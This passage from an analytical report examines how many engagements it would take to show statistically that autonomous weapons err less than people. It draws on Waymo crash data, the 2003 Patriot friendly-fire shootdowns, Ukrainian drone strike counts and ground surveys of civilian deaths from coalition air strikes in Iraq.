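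If the cars' true rate is a third of the human rate, a test with 80% power requires about 415 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance in spring 2027, while RAND's 100 cars would have needed 19 years.

### What the count depended on

Counting crashes worked for Waymo's cars under five conditions. Counting a weapon's errors in the same way would require meeting those conditions or finding substitutes for them.

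1. People and machines share a unit of exposure. Both drive miles, and the US government publishes how many miles people drive in each urban area. Without mileage the method fails even for cars. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes that passed the institute's test, but it published too little about its mileage for anyone to calculate a rate. Jang's way round this was to compare the mix of crash types, which cannot tell anyone whether the cars crash more or less often than people.

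2. The human record is large enough. Waymo tested how large it has to be. It took its 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, which was 71% fewer than people would have had, and shrank the human record from its real size of 17.8 billion miles. The result stayed significant even with 10 million human miles, and above 100 million the interval hardly changed. At the human rate, 100 million miles contain about 165 crashes and 10 million contain about 16. For an improvement this large, then, a benchmark needs a hundred or two human errors at most, but someone has to have recorded them, along with the exposure.

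3. The law compels operators to report crashes, and the regulator enforces it. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023 and the company failed to report the crash fully, NHTSA imposed a consent order. The people whom a car hits can also report the crash themselves, by calling the police or claiming compensation. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Even so, IIHS's president called the present data system not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion, partly because people have to read each report.

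4. Minor harms can stand in for major ones, at least roughly. Injury crashes gave an answer years before deaths could, as Driverless Future predicted, though nobody yet knows the ratio of minor to fatal crashes when software drives. Among human drivers, roughly one crash in ten that causes a serious injury or worse is fatal. Waymo's city figures imply one serious crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, so the two fatal crashes are probably among its three. Two deaths are too few to establish a different ratio, but they are a good reason not to read the 95% reduction in serious crashes as a 95% reduction in deaths.

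5. The company chooses the streets. Waymo decides when to enter a city and which roads to use there, and its benchmark covers human driving in the same places. None of its five areas has much snow. The count also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a comparison. In October and November 2026 its cars were involved in 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision, according to AutoSpies. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere, as CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reported.

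## Combat records: how many engagements there are and how alike they are

Waymo's cars add more than 4 million miles to their record every week. Some weapons cannot build up a record that fast, because wars are rare and most weapons stay in storage. Others have been used in more engagements in recent wars than the formulas require, but many of those engagements are so alike that they add little evidence.

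### From 11 engagements to 819,737

The shortest records come from missile defence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counted 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq by American Patriot batteries, which track aircraft and missiles by radar and fire missiles to shoot them down. By contrast, the air defences of the United Arab Emirates had dealt with 414 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,914 drones from Iran by 29 March 2026, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026). This total of 2,343 objects covers a whole country's defences, not a single weapon.

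Air campaigns produce thousands of strikes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, but many of those sorties attacked nothing. This report uses 10,000 strikes as a round figure for a large campaign.

Small attack drones have by far the most engagements. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025, nearly 240,000 of them on soldiers (*Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results*). By about June 2026 it had verified more than 800,000 for that year (*The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets*, 2026). The drones hit more than 181,000 targets in May, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov*.

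The table applies the earlier formulas to these counts, with the same assumptions.

| Record | Engagements | Upper confidence bound if there were no errors | Lowest human error rate at which it could show that a machine halves errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot, Iraq, 2003 | 11 | 24% | too few at any realistic rate |
| Emirati air defences, to 29 March 2026 | 2,343 | 0.13% | 0.85% |
| Large air campaign (illustration) | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
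| Ukrainian drones, 2025 | 819,737 | 0.0004% | 0.0024% |

So there are sometimes enough engagements to compare people with machines. If sample size were the only concern, drone engagements in Ukraine could settle almost any such comparison.

The Ukrainian totals, however, are a poor source of data on errors because they count hits on enemy targets, for which units earn points that they exchange for equipment. They also cover drones in general, not only autonomous weapons. If software selected the target in 1% of the 2025 strikes, there were about 8,200 autonomous engagements. If people err in 1% of engagements, that is enough to show that a machine halves the error rate, which takes 2,000 engagements, but not that it cuts the rate by 20%, which takes 14,400. If the share were 2%, there would be enough for both. The strikes in which a pilot chose the target could supply the human benchmark,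 if someone confirmed what they hit.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Nine of the 11 Patriot engagements in Iraq were against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. The other two engagements destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three crew members.

In late March 2003 a battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes how the remaining safeguards failed. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by their replies to a coded radio signal did not work. The battery was in a mode that required an operator to approve each shot, but the operator accepted the software's classification.

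After that the Army kept its Patriots on standby, so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery's computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but either did not know or had forgotten that it was in automatic mode. It fired at once, and its missile hit an American F/A-18 flying nearby. This was a wrongful engagement, but why the missile hit the F/A-18 is still unclear. Each interceptor carries its own radar, as MIT Technology Review explains, so this one may have locked on to the nearest aircraft. Hawley says instead that the software misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile.

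The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that batteries received little information from other radars and aircraft. The Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but not a month with nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly flights. The board recommended giving operators more control.

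Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot software could misclassify targets. Later upgrades did not fully fix this, and operators' training, which consisted largely of routine drills, did not cover it. The Army's air defence branch also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

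Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements were wrongful, an error rate of 18%, which the Army considered unacceptable. The exact 95% interval runs from about 2% to 52%, so the true rate could be one error in 50 engagements or one in two. The interval does exclude a rate of 1%, at which the chance of two or more errors in 11 engagements would be about 0.5%. The record is therefore enough to show that the Patriot was unsafe, but even 11 engagements without an error would have been too few to show that it was safe.

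The 18% also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 instead of nine, the same two shootdowns would have given an error rate of about 2%, even though the batteries would have been no better at recognising friendly aircraft. The board looked instead at how often Patriots observed friendly aircraft. It reasoned that, with some 60 batteries deployed, this may have happened millions of times, so even a very small chance of failure could lead to a shootdown. Pilots deciding whether to fly near a Patriot would want the rate per friendly flight, which was two in 41,000, or about one in 20,000, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 18 per 100,000 flights.

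The record also mixes automatic fire with shots that people approved. An operator approved the shot at the Tornado, but no one approved the shot that hit the F/A-18. Calculating an error rate for the automatic mode alone would require knowing which mode was used in each of the nine other engagements. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy one. People chose that target, so it counts as a human error.

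### What 10,000 engagements are worth

The weak identification system and the misclassifying software that caused the Patriot shootdowns were present in many batteries throughout the war. Software flaws are typically shared in this way, and Scharre warns that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in every other weapon of the same type, so many could fail at the same time.

People's errors come in clusters too. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s. One Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired all three missiles, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Newsbomb's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, though Reuters could not verify this. If the sources are right, a tally would include three wrongful engagements that probably came from a single mistaken belief about whose aircraft these were. Because soldiers differ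 from one another, another pilot might have recognised the F-15s, whereas identical weapons that receive the same sensor data will usually make the same mistake.

Statisticians handle such clusters by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that a set of related observations is worth. Suppose that each operation contains *k* engagements, and that ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two engagements in the same operation. If a single outcome has variance σ², the total number of errors in *k* independent engagements has variance *k*σ². Correlation adds *k*(*k* − 1) further terms, one for each ordered pair of engagements, and each term is ρσ². The variance becomes

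*k*σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The scatter therefore grows by the factor in brackets. Dividing the number of engagements *n* by this factor gives the number of independent engagements that would scatter as much:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

If 10,000 engagements come from 100 operations of 100 each, and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, and the engagements provide about as much information as 1,680 independent ones. When errors are rare, even a correlation this small means strong clustering. At an overall error rate of 1%, if one engagement in an operation was wrongful, any other engagement in that operation has about a 6% chance of being wrongful too.

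The number of operations matters more than the number of engagements. With ρ at 0.05, the same 10,000 engagements could be worth anything from 20 to 10,000:

| Operations | Engagements in each | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6,900 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,680 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 196 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20 |

However many engagements each operation contains, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of operations divided by ρ. For 100 operations the ceiling is 2,000, which is also the number needed to show that a machine halves a human error rate of 1%. Attacking more targets in each of those operations would bring the effective sample size closer to 2,000 but never up to it, whereas 120 operations of 100 engagements each would be enough.

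ρ is hard to estimate, because an army would have to infer it from how errors cluster, and errors are rare. If ρ were 0.01, the 10,000 engagements would count as about 5,000 independent ones, and if it were 0.2, about 480. The formula also treats separate operations as independent, which overstates the evidence when a weapon runs the same software in all of them.

Ukraine's total would still be large after the correction. With 100 strikes per operation and ρ at 0.05, the 819,737 strikes of 2025 would be equivalent to about 138,000 independent strikes. For a campaign of 10,000 strikes, the correction can determine whether there are enough strikes to show a result.

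### Twenty kinds of setting

A weapon's combat record may not include the conditions in which it errs. If its software mistakes snow-covered tractors for armoured vehicles, a record of only summer operations will not show this error, however long it is. Three hundred error-free engagements against vehicles in open desert by day support the claim that the error rate is below 1% in those conditions, but they do not support the same claim about a town at night.

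Even a count of engagements from one force can mix different tasks. One Ukrainian branch claimed to have hit 2,379 targets in a single day, including 379 drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces Hit 2,379 Russian Targets in One Day*. Attacking another drone requires little of the skill a weapon needs to tell a soldier from a farmer.

To claim an error rate below 1% in each of 20 kinds of setting, an army needs about 300 error-free engagements in each, or 6,000 in all. If it spreads only 300 engagements evenly over the settings, each gets 15. A weapon that makes no errors in 19 settings but attacks the wrong target one time in ten in the last has about a 20% chance of getting through those 15 without an error, which would leave the problem undetected.

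A weapon would have to be far better than the limit to be likely to pass a test of 6,000 engagements without an error. One that errs once in 2,000 engagements in every setting is 20 times better than the limit, but it has only a 5% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, its true error rate would have to be about one in 27,000. The army could allow one error in each setting, but it would then need 474 engagements per setting, or about 9,500 in all. The weapon that errs once in 2,000 would pass that test about 61% of the time.

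Road records are the best available evidence on how well a safety record carries over to a new setting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) compared 648 crashes that Waymo reported in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. These include minor contact, so the crash rates are higher than those for injury crashes.

| City | Crashes | Estimated million miles | Crashes per million miles |
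| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 |

Pooling data from the other three cities would have predicted about 345 crashes in Phoenix, but the actual number was 134. The same method would have predicted 38 in Austin, which had 74. Jang tested this more formally by leaving out each city in turn, and found that a single pooled rate predicted the missing city far worse than models that allowed the rate to vary by city.

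The true differences are probably smaller, because Jang estimated each city's miles from its share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven, which understates recent driving in newer cities such as Austin and so inflates their crash rates. But these are the same company's cars in cities it chose, and a weapon that moves from attacking convoys in a desert to attacking vehicles in a city probably faces a bigger change.

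An army could reduce the 6,000 engagements needed in each setting by using evidence from similar battlefields, as Jang's model does with cities. To predict the crash rate in a new city, the model gives heavy weight to cities with similar streets, such as Austin for Denver and San Francisco for Boston. But its forecasts for new cities are extremely wide. Before any local driving, the 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range. The central forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver, between 0.7 and 1.2, are also well below the rate in any of the four cities that supplied the data, which is a reason to distrust them.

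A little local evidence changes such a forecast a lot. After a million miles in Miami, the central estimate would be 0.3 if the cars had no crashes and 2.1 if they had three. In Jang's simulations, it took about twelve cities to detect whether the measure of similarity improves predictions. More crashes in the same four cities would not be enough. An army that wants to use evidence from one setting in another would likewise have to fight in many settings to learn which are alike.

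### Enemies who adapt and software that changes

Scharre points out that military systems differ from power plants and spacecraft because an opponent is trying to make them fail. Waymo's cars don't face this problem either, since nobody on the road gains anything by making one crash. An enemy can feed a weapon false data or exploit its predictable behaviour, and some of its weaknesses are hard for its makers to foresee. In one study Scharre describes, image-recognition software identified patterns resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

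Past engagements are a poor guide to future ones because the enemy adapts. Suppose a drone attacks one model of army truck and makes five errors in its first 1,000 engagements. The enemy responds by moving supplies in ordinary lorries. The drone's operators then add lorries to its target category, so its software must distinguish military lorries from civilian ones that look the same. Its error rate may rise tenfold, and nothing in the first 1,000 engagements would have shown this. The same tactic can deceive soldiers, but some will become suspicious and tell the others, while identical drones will keep making the same mistake until someone updates them.

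The Army developed a new software build for the Patriot to correct many of the deficiencies that the war had revealed, and Scharre reports that the Army has since fixed the problems behind the shootdowns. The 18% error rate and the nine successful engagements therefore come from a system that no longer exists.

The same difficulty arises with cars. Waymo's crashes in Jang's 11 months of data involved three software versions. In the model, a typical version differs from the average by a factor of about 2.8, and a typical city by about 1.5. Both figures are very uncertain because they are based on only three versions and four cities. Some of the difference between versions may also come from errors in the miles assigned to each, which Jang estimated from company totals for each city.

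Frequent software updates limit how much evidence can accumulate. At Ukraine's pace of May 2026, if 1% of strikes were autonomous, there would be about 1,800 autonomous engagements a month. If the software changed every month, no version would reach the 2,000 engagements needed to show that it halves a human error rate of 1%. Analysts could include engagements from earlier versions at reduced weight. If each update halved the weight of all earlier engagements, the full record would never count as more than two months of strikes, or about 3,600 engagements. With 100 strikes per operation and ρ at 0.05, those 3,600 would count as about 600 independent engagements. That is enough to show that a machine removes nine errors in ten, which takes 470, but less than a third of the 2,000 needed to show that it removes half.

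## Combat records: unconfirmed errors and an uncertain human benchmark

A long combat record is little use for measuring errors unless someone finds out which engagements were wrongful. A drone's video may show a truck blowing up but not who was driving it. The detection rate is the share of wrongful engagements that someone later recognises and records as such. If soldiers attack the wrong target once in 100 engagements and the detection rate is 60%, their army will record an error rate of 0.6%.

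### How an error gets into the record

The best-documented example is the air war that an American-led coalition began in 2014 against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. Khan and Gopal (2017) describe how the coalition checked its strikes in *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine investigation. Aircrews and other staff reviewed the video after each attack. The coalition opened an internal assessment if they noticed signs of civilians or if someone outside reported deaths. It called a report "credible" if the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. The coalition found most of the deaths it acknowledged through its own reviews.

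Video from the air doesn't show people inside buildings, and it often ends before rescuers reach them. The footage of a strike on a house in the Zerai district of Mosul in January 2017 lasted 82 seconds and showed no dead civilians, so the military rejected a report of deaths. Khan's 2021 follow-up investigation, republished on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, found that 16 civilians had died. The Pentagon had accepted the deaths in 2020.

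Video also cannot correct a mistaken belief about the target. In September 2015 coalition aircraft destroyed the Mosul homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, killing four family members. The coalition posted the video online and described it as showing the destruction of a car-bomb factory. Its staff judged the report of civilian deaths credible within six weeks, but left the deaths out of the public tally through what a spokesman called "an administrative oversight". Razzo waited 15 months for the coalition to confirm the strike. During those months, anyone counting errors from the published record would have counted the strike as a success.

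Formal damage assessment has three stages, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target, so a precise hit on the wrong building can pass them. In the third, analysts review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened. After the strike on the school in Minab, the military completed the first two stages within a week and concluded that the United States was responsible, but by early July it had not begun the third. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace it.

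Minab was an unusually easy error to detect. The strike killed more than 150 people, and Iranian state media released video of it. A mistaken strike on an empty civilian warehouse would have left much less evidence. Satellite images show that the wall between the school and the naval base was built between 2013 and 2016, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Reports of outdated intelligence suggest that planners chose the building believing it to be military, which would make this a wrongful engagement. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). One error in 1,000 would be a rate of 0.1% only if someone had checked the other 999 targets.

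Families, journalists and monitoring groups also report errors. According to Piper, Dyke and Varghese, the coalition compared these claims with its strike logs and sometimes asked for details such as a building's coordinates. In a letter that Airwars (2017) published, the coalition's former commander, Stephen Townsend, gave the outcomes of 270 claims from Airwars, a London group that collects local reports of civilian deaths. Coalition staff had classed 258 as non-credible. For 119 of these they had no record of a strike nearby, and 60 were too vague about date and place. The other 79 lacked evidence or were still under assessment.

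The coalition's logs have gaps, however. Air Force analysts told Khan and Gopal that the coalition had probably not bombed the water plant in Qaiyara, because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away. But the coalition had itself published a video of a direct hit on the plant. The coalition also does not always collect good evidence from outside sources. It found insufficient evidence that an April 2017 strike in Mosul's Sakkak neighbourhood had harmed civilians. According to Human Rights Watch's *US-led Coalition in Iraq's Lame Boast on Civilian Death Inquiries* (2017), a witness had named 13 dead, and the coalition did not take up an offer of his contact details.

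An army's records can also include errors it did not make. The Intercept (2021) reported that the Pentagon once accepted responsibility for 50 civilian deaths in 11 air strikes, most of which its allies had carried out.

Visiting the site can settle many of these doubts, but the military rarely does so. In the 1,311 internal assessments that the New York Times obtained, investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. A military spokesman said that investigators may be unable to reach hostile territory.

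Visitors to strike sites miss things too. When Khan and Gopal reached the bombed towns, families with ties to ISIS had fled or were in camps, so the survey leaves out their dead children. A visitor who finds no sign of an enemy months later also cannot be sure that none was there on the day of the strike. Near Qaiyara's rail yard, an informant had seen an ISIS mortar under some trees, but the fighters moved it before the coalition attacked, and the strike killed five members of one family.

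### A ground survey of 103 air strikes

Khan and Gopal tried to examine every air strike in three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had controlled, whether or not anyone had complained about the strike. They chose the centres of the small town of Shura and the larger town of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul. The two journalists went from house to house with police officers and other local people, used satellite images to find sites they had missed, and excluded damage from ground fighting and demolitions. That left 103 air strikes. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and traces of ISIS, and checked each reported death with health officials, security forces or local administrators.

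The Iraqi air force had bombed the same places, so the coalition's analysts compared the 103 sites with their logs. Thirty lay within 50 metres of a recorded coalition strike, and six of those 30 strikes (20%) had killed civilians. Within 600 metres there were 65 strikes, of which 15 (23%) had killed civilians. Khan and Gopal summarised the whole sample as one strike in five. That rate is 31 times as high as the one in the coalition's own data, in which 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157, had killed civilians.

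Six strikes in 30 is a small count, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 39%, and the true uncertainty is larger because strikes in the same town often relied on the same informants. But chance cannot explain the gap between 0.6% and 20%. The coalition had not recorded these deaths elsewhere either. In Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), Khan said that it had not acknowledged any of the 75 deaths in the sample. By the same rule as for error-free trials, if the coalition had detected a share *d* of its deadly strikes, the chance that it would miss all 15 would be (1 − *d*)¹⁵, which falls to 5% when *d* is 18%. On this evidence, its detection rate in these places was probably below 18%.

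The comparison's main weakness is that the two rates cover different sets of strikes. Khan and Gopal surveyed towns, while the official figure covers all of Iraq, including strikes far from any houses. The coalition had reported about 450 strikes "near Qaiyara", meaning the whole district, and had acknowledged civilian deaths in two of them, later changing one to an injury. In the town centre, the survey found 40 strikes, 13 of them deadly. If the coalition carried out all 13 and its other strikes in the district killed nobody, the district's rate would be about 3%, far below one in five but still more than six times the rate the coalition had acknowledged there. Some of the 13 may have been Iraqi strikes, which would narrow the gap further.

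Khan and Gopal argue that their sample is more likely to understate the harm than overstate it. It leaves out western Mosul, which may have suffered the most civilian deaths, and every strike after December 2016, when more commanders gained authority to call in attacks. The coalition also had better informants in the sampled area than in some other provinces. These are good reasons to think that one in five is not too high for Iraqi towns, but weaker reasons to apply that figure to the whole air war.

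### The military's reply and later checks

Three weeks after publication, the coalition had not publicly commented on the survey. In his letter, written two months earlier, Townsend had argued against outside counts in general, saying that critics rely on scant information from questionable sources and cannot assess strikes in as much detail as the coalition can. He put the share of engagements with a credible report of civilian casualties at 0.32%. His figures of 24,160 strikes and 51,038 engagements imply about two engagements per strike, so 0.32% per engagement is roughly 0.7% per strike, close to the official rate of one strike in 157. Comparing a machine's errors per engagement with a human rate per strike would therefore make the machine's errors look about half as frequent as they are.

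In *Response to The New York Times' "Civilian Casualty Files"*, a personal view from the Air War College, Renner points out that Khan's team visited 103 strike sites, whereas coalition aircraft delivered more than 118,000 munitions. But a sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the fraction of the whole it covers. A better objection is that the 103 sites may not be typical, because towns differ from open country. Jeffrey Harrigian, the American air commander at the time, told Khan and Gopal that the truth would take "a combination of both" the view from the air and the view from the ground.

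Khan's 2021 investigation started from the military's own files. The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible. New York Times reporters visited the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others. Where the military's death toll came from earlier ground work by journalists or campaigners, it roughly matched the reporters' count. In the remaining cases, the reporters found nearly twice as many dead as the military had. Because these visits began with reports of harm, they can test how well the military judged such reports but, unlike the house-to-house survey, cannot supply a rate per strike.

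Disputes over the number of dead affect an error rate less than disputes over whether the attack was wrongful. In one release, the coalition accepted 18 deaths in 10 of 68 cases, while Airwars estimated between 45 and 166 for the same incidents, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022).

The same problem affects more recent records. The Pentagon first said that its 53-day campaign in Yemen in 2025 had caused no civilian deaths or injuries. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since reviewed dozens of strikes and concluded that three attacks in April 2025 "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. NBC News reported this from documents and sources, as relayed in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Accused of Jaw-Dropping War Cover-Up*. An analyst who used the campaign as a human benchmark before the review would have recorded those attacks as harming no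 civilians. Totals also depend on which operations they include. The Pentagon's count of 153 civilians killed in 2025 omits its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

### Civilian deaths and wrong targets

These rates also count attacks on real enemy positions that harmed civilians nearby, so none of them is a rate of wrongful engagements. CENTCOM's monthly coalition report, *Combined Joint Task Force*, lists a January 2017 strike on an Al Qaida facility in Sarmada, Syria, that harmed one civilian. If the facility was what the coalition believed it to be, the engagement was not wrongful. Casualty counts also miss some wrongful engagements, such as an attack on an empty civilian building.

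Khan and Gopal tried to find the reason for each strike that killed civilians. In about a third of them, the civilians had died near an ISIS target. In about half, they could find no ISIS target nearby. Since one in five strikes killed civilians, a rough estimate is that 10% of all strikes hit the wrong target. This may be too high, because a target can move away, as the mortar did.

The Pentagon's later files list misidentification as a factor in 4% of cases, but it was a major factor in 17% of cases at the sites the New York Times visited. In a footnote to a 2018 military study, two American researchers had predicted that the military would systematically undercount misidentifications when it had few troops on the ground. Aircrews can see a pedestrian walk into the frame, but if they mistake a family for fighters, nothing on the screen reveals the mistake.

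The table applies the formula for showing that a machine halves the human error rate to these figures. The last two rows multiply shares from different samples, so they give only orders of magnitude.

| | Official records | Ground checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes that killed civilians | 0.64% | 20% |
| Strikes needed to show that a machine halves this rate | about 3,150 | about 100 |
| Strikes on the wrong target | about 0.025% | 3.4% to 10% |
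| Strikes needed to show that a machine halves this rate | about 79,000 | 200 to 590 |

(With the binomial distribution, the figure of 100 falls to a little over 80.)

A campaign of 10,000 independent strikes would be more than enough for the comparison in three of the four cases but far too small in the other, so planners would first have to decide which human record to believe.

Whether a machine makes fewer errors than people also depends on the benchmark. Suppose 2% of a machine's strikes kill civilians and investigators find every case. That is three times the official rate for people, and about 400 strikes would be enough to show that the machine is worse. It is also one-tenth of the survey's rate, and 22 strikes with no more than one error would be enough to show that the machine is better. Both results would be statistically sound, so two careful analysts could reach opposite conclusions.

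Heller's argument that machines will do better than real soldiers rests in large part on humans performing poorly. If one air strike in ten hits the wrong target, there is a lot of room for improvement. But the ground survey covers air strikes in Iraqi towns, where analysts often worked from old intelligence, so the errors it found are weak evidence about infantry or air defence. A machine working from the same outdated target list would have destroyed the same houses.

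### When errors by people and machines are not equally visible

The formula that treats the human rate as uncertain doesn't solve this problem, because it allows only for chance in the two counts. Larger counts reduce the effect of chance, but they still leave out errors that nobody detects.

Suppose that people and a machine both attack the wrong target in 1% of engagements, but investigators recognise 60% of the human errors and only 30% of the machine's. The recorded error rates are then 0.6% for people and 0.3% for the machine, so the machine appears to make half as many errors even though the true rates are equal.

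| Engagements on each side | Human errors recorded | Machine errors recorded | Machine's recorded rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3 | 13% to 200% |
| 10,000 | 60 | 30 | 32% to 78% |
| 100,000 | 600 | 300 | 44% to 57% |

The true share is 100%. With 1,000 engagements each for the machine and for people, the interval includes 100%. With 10,000 each, it usually excludes 100%, and a superiority test at the 5% significance level would wrongly show the machine to be better more than nine times in ten. Another tenfold increase in data would narrow the interval but leave it centered on the wrong value.

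The recorded ratio of machine errors to human errors equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates. A machine that makes twice as many errors as people will therefore look better if investigators are less than half as likely to find each one. A very large recorded improvement is more reliable evidence. If a machine's recorded error rate were a twentieth of the human rate, investigators would have to be 20 times worse at finding its errors before the advantage disappeared. That is a large gap, but the official and surveyed rates in Iraq differ by more than a factor of 20.

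When a machine replaces people, its errors are likely to be detected at a different rate from theirs. A pilot who steers a drone into a vehicle watches it until impact. A drone that finishes its attack after losing its radio link sends no picture back, so if it hits a farmer's van, its own side may never know. Machine errors could also be detected more often than human ones, since a machine might store sensor data from every engagement while soldiers rely on memory. If the detection rates in the example were swapped, the same machine would appear to make errors twice as often as people.

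How many errors are detected also depends on who investigates. In March 2026, after staff cuts, Central Command had one person working on reducing civilian casualties, a US official told NPR. Journalists and other outside investigators, who need access to the site, supplied about 37% of the civilian casualty reports that the military judged credible in the war against ISIS. If a military compared its pilots' record in one war with its machines' record in a later one, any difference could therefore reflect changes in scrutiny as well as in error rates. Errors against friendly forces are a partial exception, because an air force will notice that one of its own aircraft is missing.

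### Why the road figures can be corrected

Road records are incomplete too. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS. Researchers can allow for this because they have estimated the missing share. If a third are missing, 100 reported injury crashes imply about 150 in total. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that a quarter of injuries are missed, which would make the total about 133. Analysts can run a calculation with both numbers and see whether the conclusion changes. Applying the same method to the Iraqi strikes would mean multiplying the official count by some number between 1 and 31.

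Measuring the detection rate in war would require visits to randomly chosen sites of strikes by both people and the machine, including sites with no report of harm. If the true error rate were 1%, investigators would have to visit about 2,000 sites for each to find 20 errors. Suppose the army's files already recorded 12 of the 20 human errors and 6 of the 20 machine errors. The detection rate would then lie between 36% and 81% for people and between 12% and 54% for the machine. These intervals overlap, so even 4,000 visits might not establish that the two rates differ. The visits would also measure both error rates directly, leaving the army little need to estimate them from its files. Khan and Gopal took more than a year to visit nearly 150 sites, after the fighting there had ended.

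## Weapon trials and side-by-side tests of people and machines

Testers on a range know what every target is because they put it there. Trials therefore avoid the main weakness of combat records, in which many wrongful engagements may go unnoticed. But live trials are expensive, so armies run few of them, and the testers decide what the weapon will encounter.

### From components to live fire

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to start by running single components, such as a target detector and its camera, on large batches of cases. Next they simulate the whole system and run its software on the computer it will use in the field. They can then expose the real vehicle to simulated threats. In a live developmental test, the vehicle operates on a closed range and the testers control what it senses. In an operational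 test, it joins a realistic exercise with the people and equipment it will work with.

The early stages are simplified, so they can cover enormous numbers of cases. Operational tests are the most accurate, but the guidebook describes them as expensive, slow and unable to cover many circumstances.

Suppose a weapon takes 20 live shots and attacks the right target every time. The upper confidence bound on its error rate is still about 14%, and one attack on the wrong target among the 20 would raise it to about 22%.

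The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", as Wood (2023) notes in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* If the threshold were one wrongful engagement in 1,000, showing by live fire alone that a weapon met it would take about 3,000 error-free shots. Explosive weapons already face far stricter limits. Before they enter service, analysts typically have to establish that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million, according to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon. Demonstrating even the one-in-a-million limit would take three million trials without a failure, so the evidence has to come from analysis.

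Testers have few live shots, so they should choose them carefully. The guidebook recommends skipping conditions in which earlier tests have already shown that the software will fail or easily succeed, since testers would learn little from another test there. This is a good way to find faults, but the error rate in such trials is not the error rate in war. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target in five of 50 trials under difficult conditions and never errs in easy ones. If difficult conditions make up 2% of real engagements, its overall error rate is about 0.2%. If they make up 40%, it is about 4%. Estimating the overall rate therefore requires knowing how often each condition will arise, which Sparrow and colleagues expect to be unknown for autonomous systems, even before an enemy interferes.

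### Situations that nobody tested

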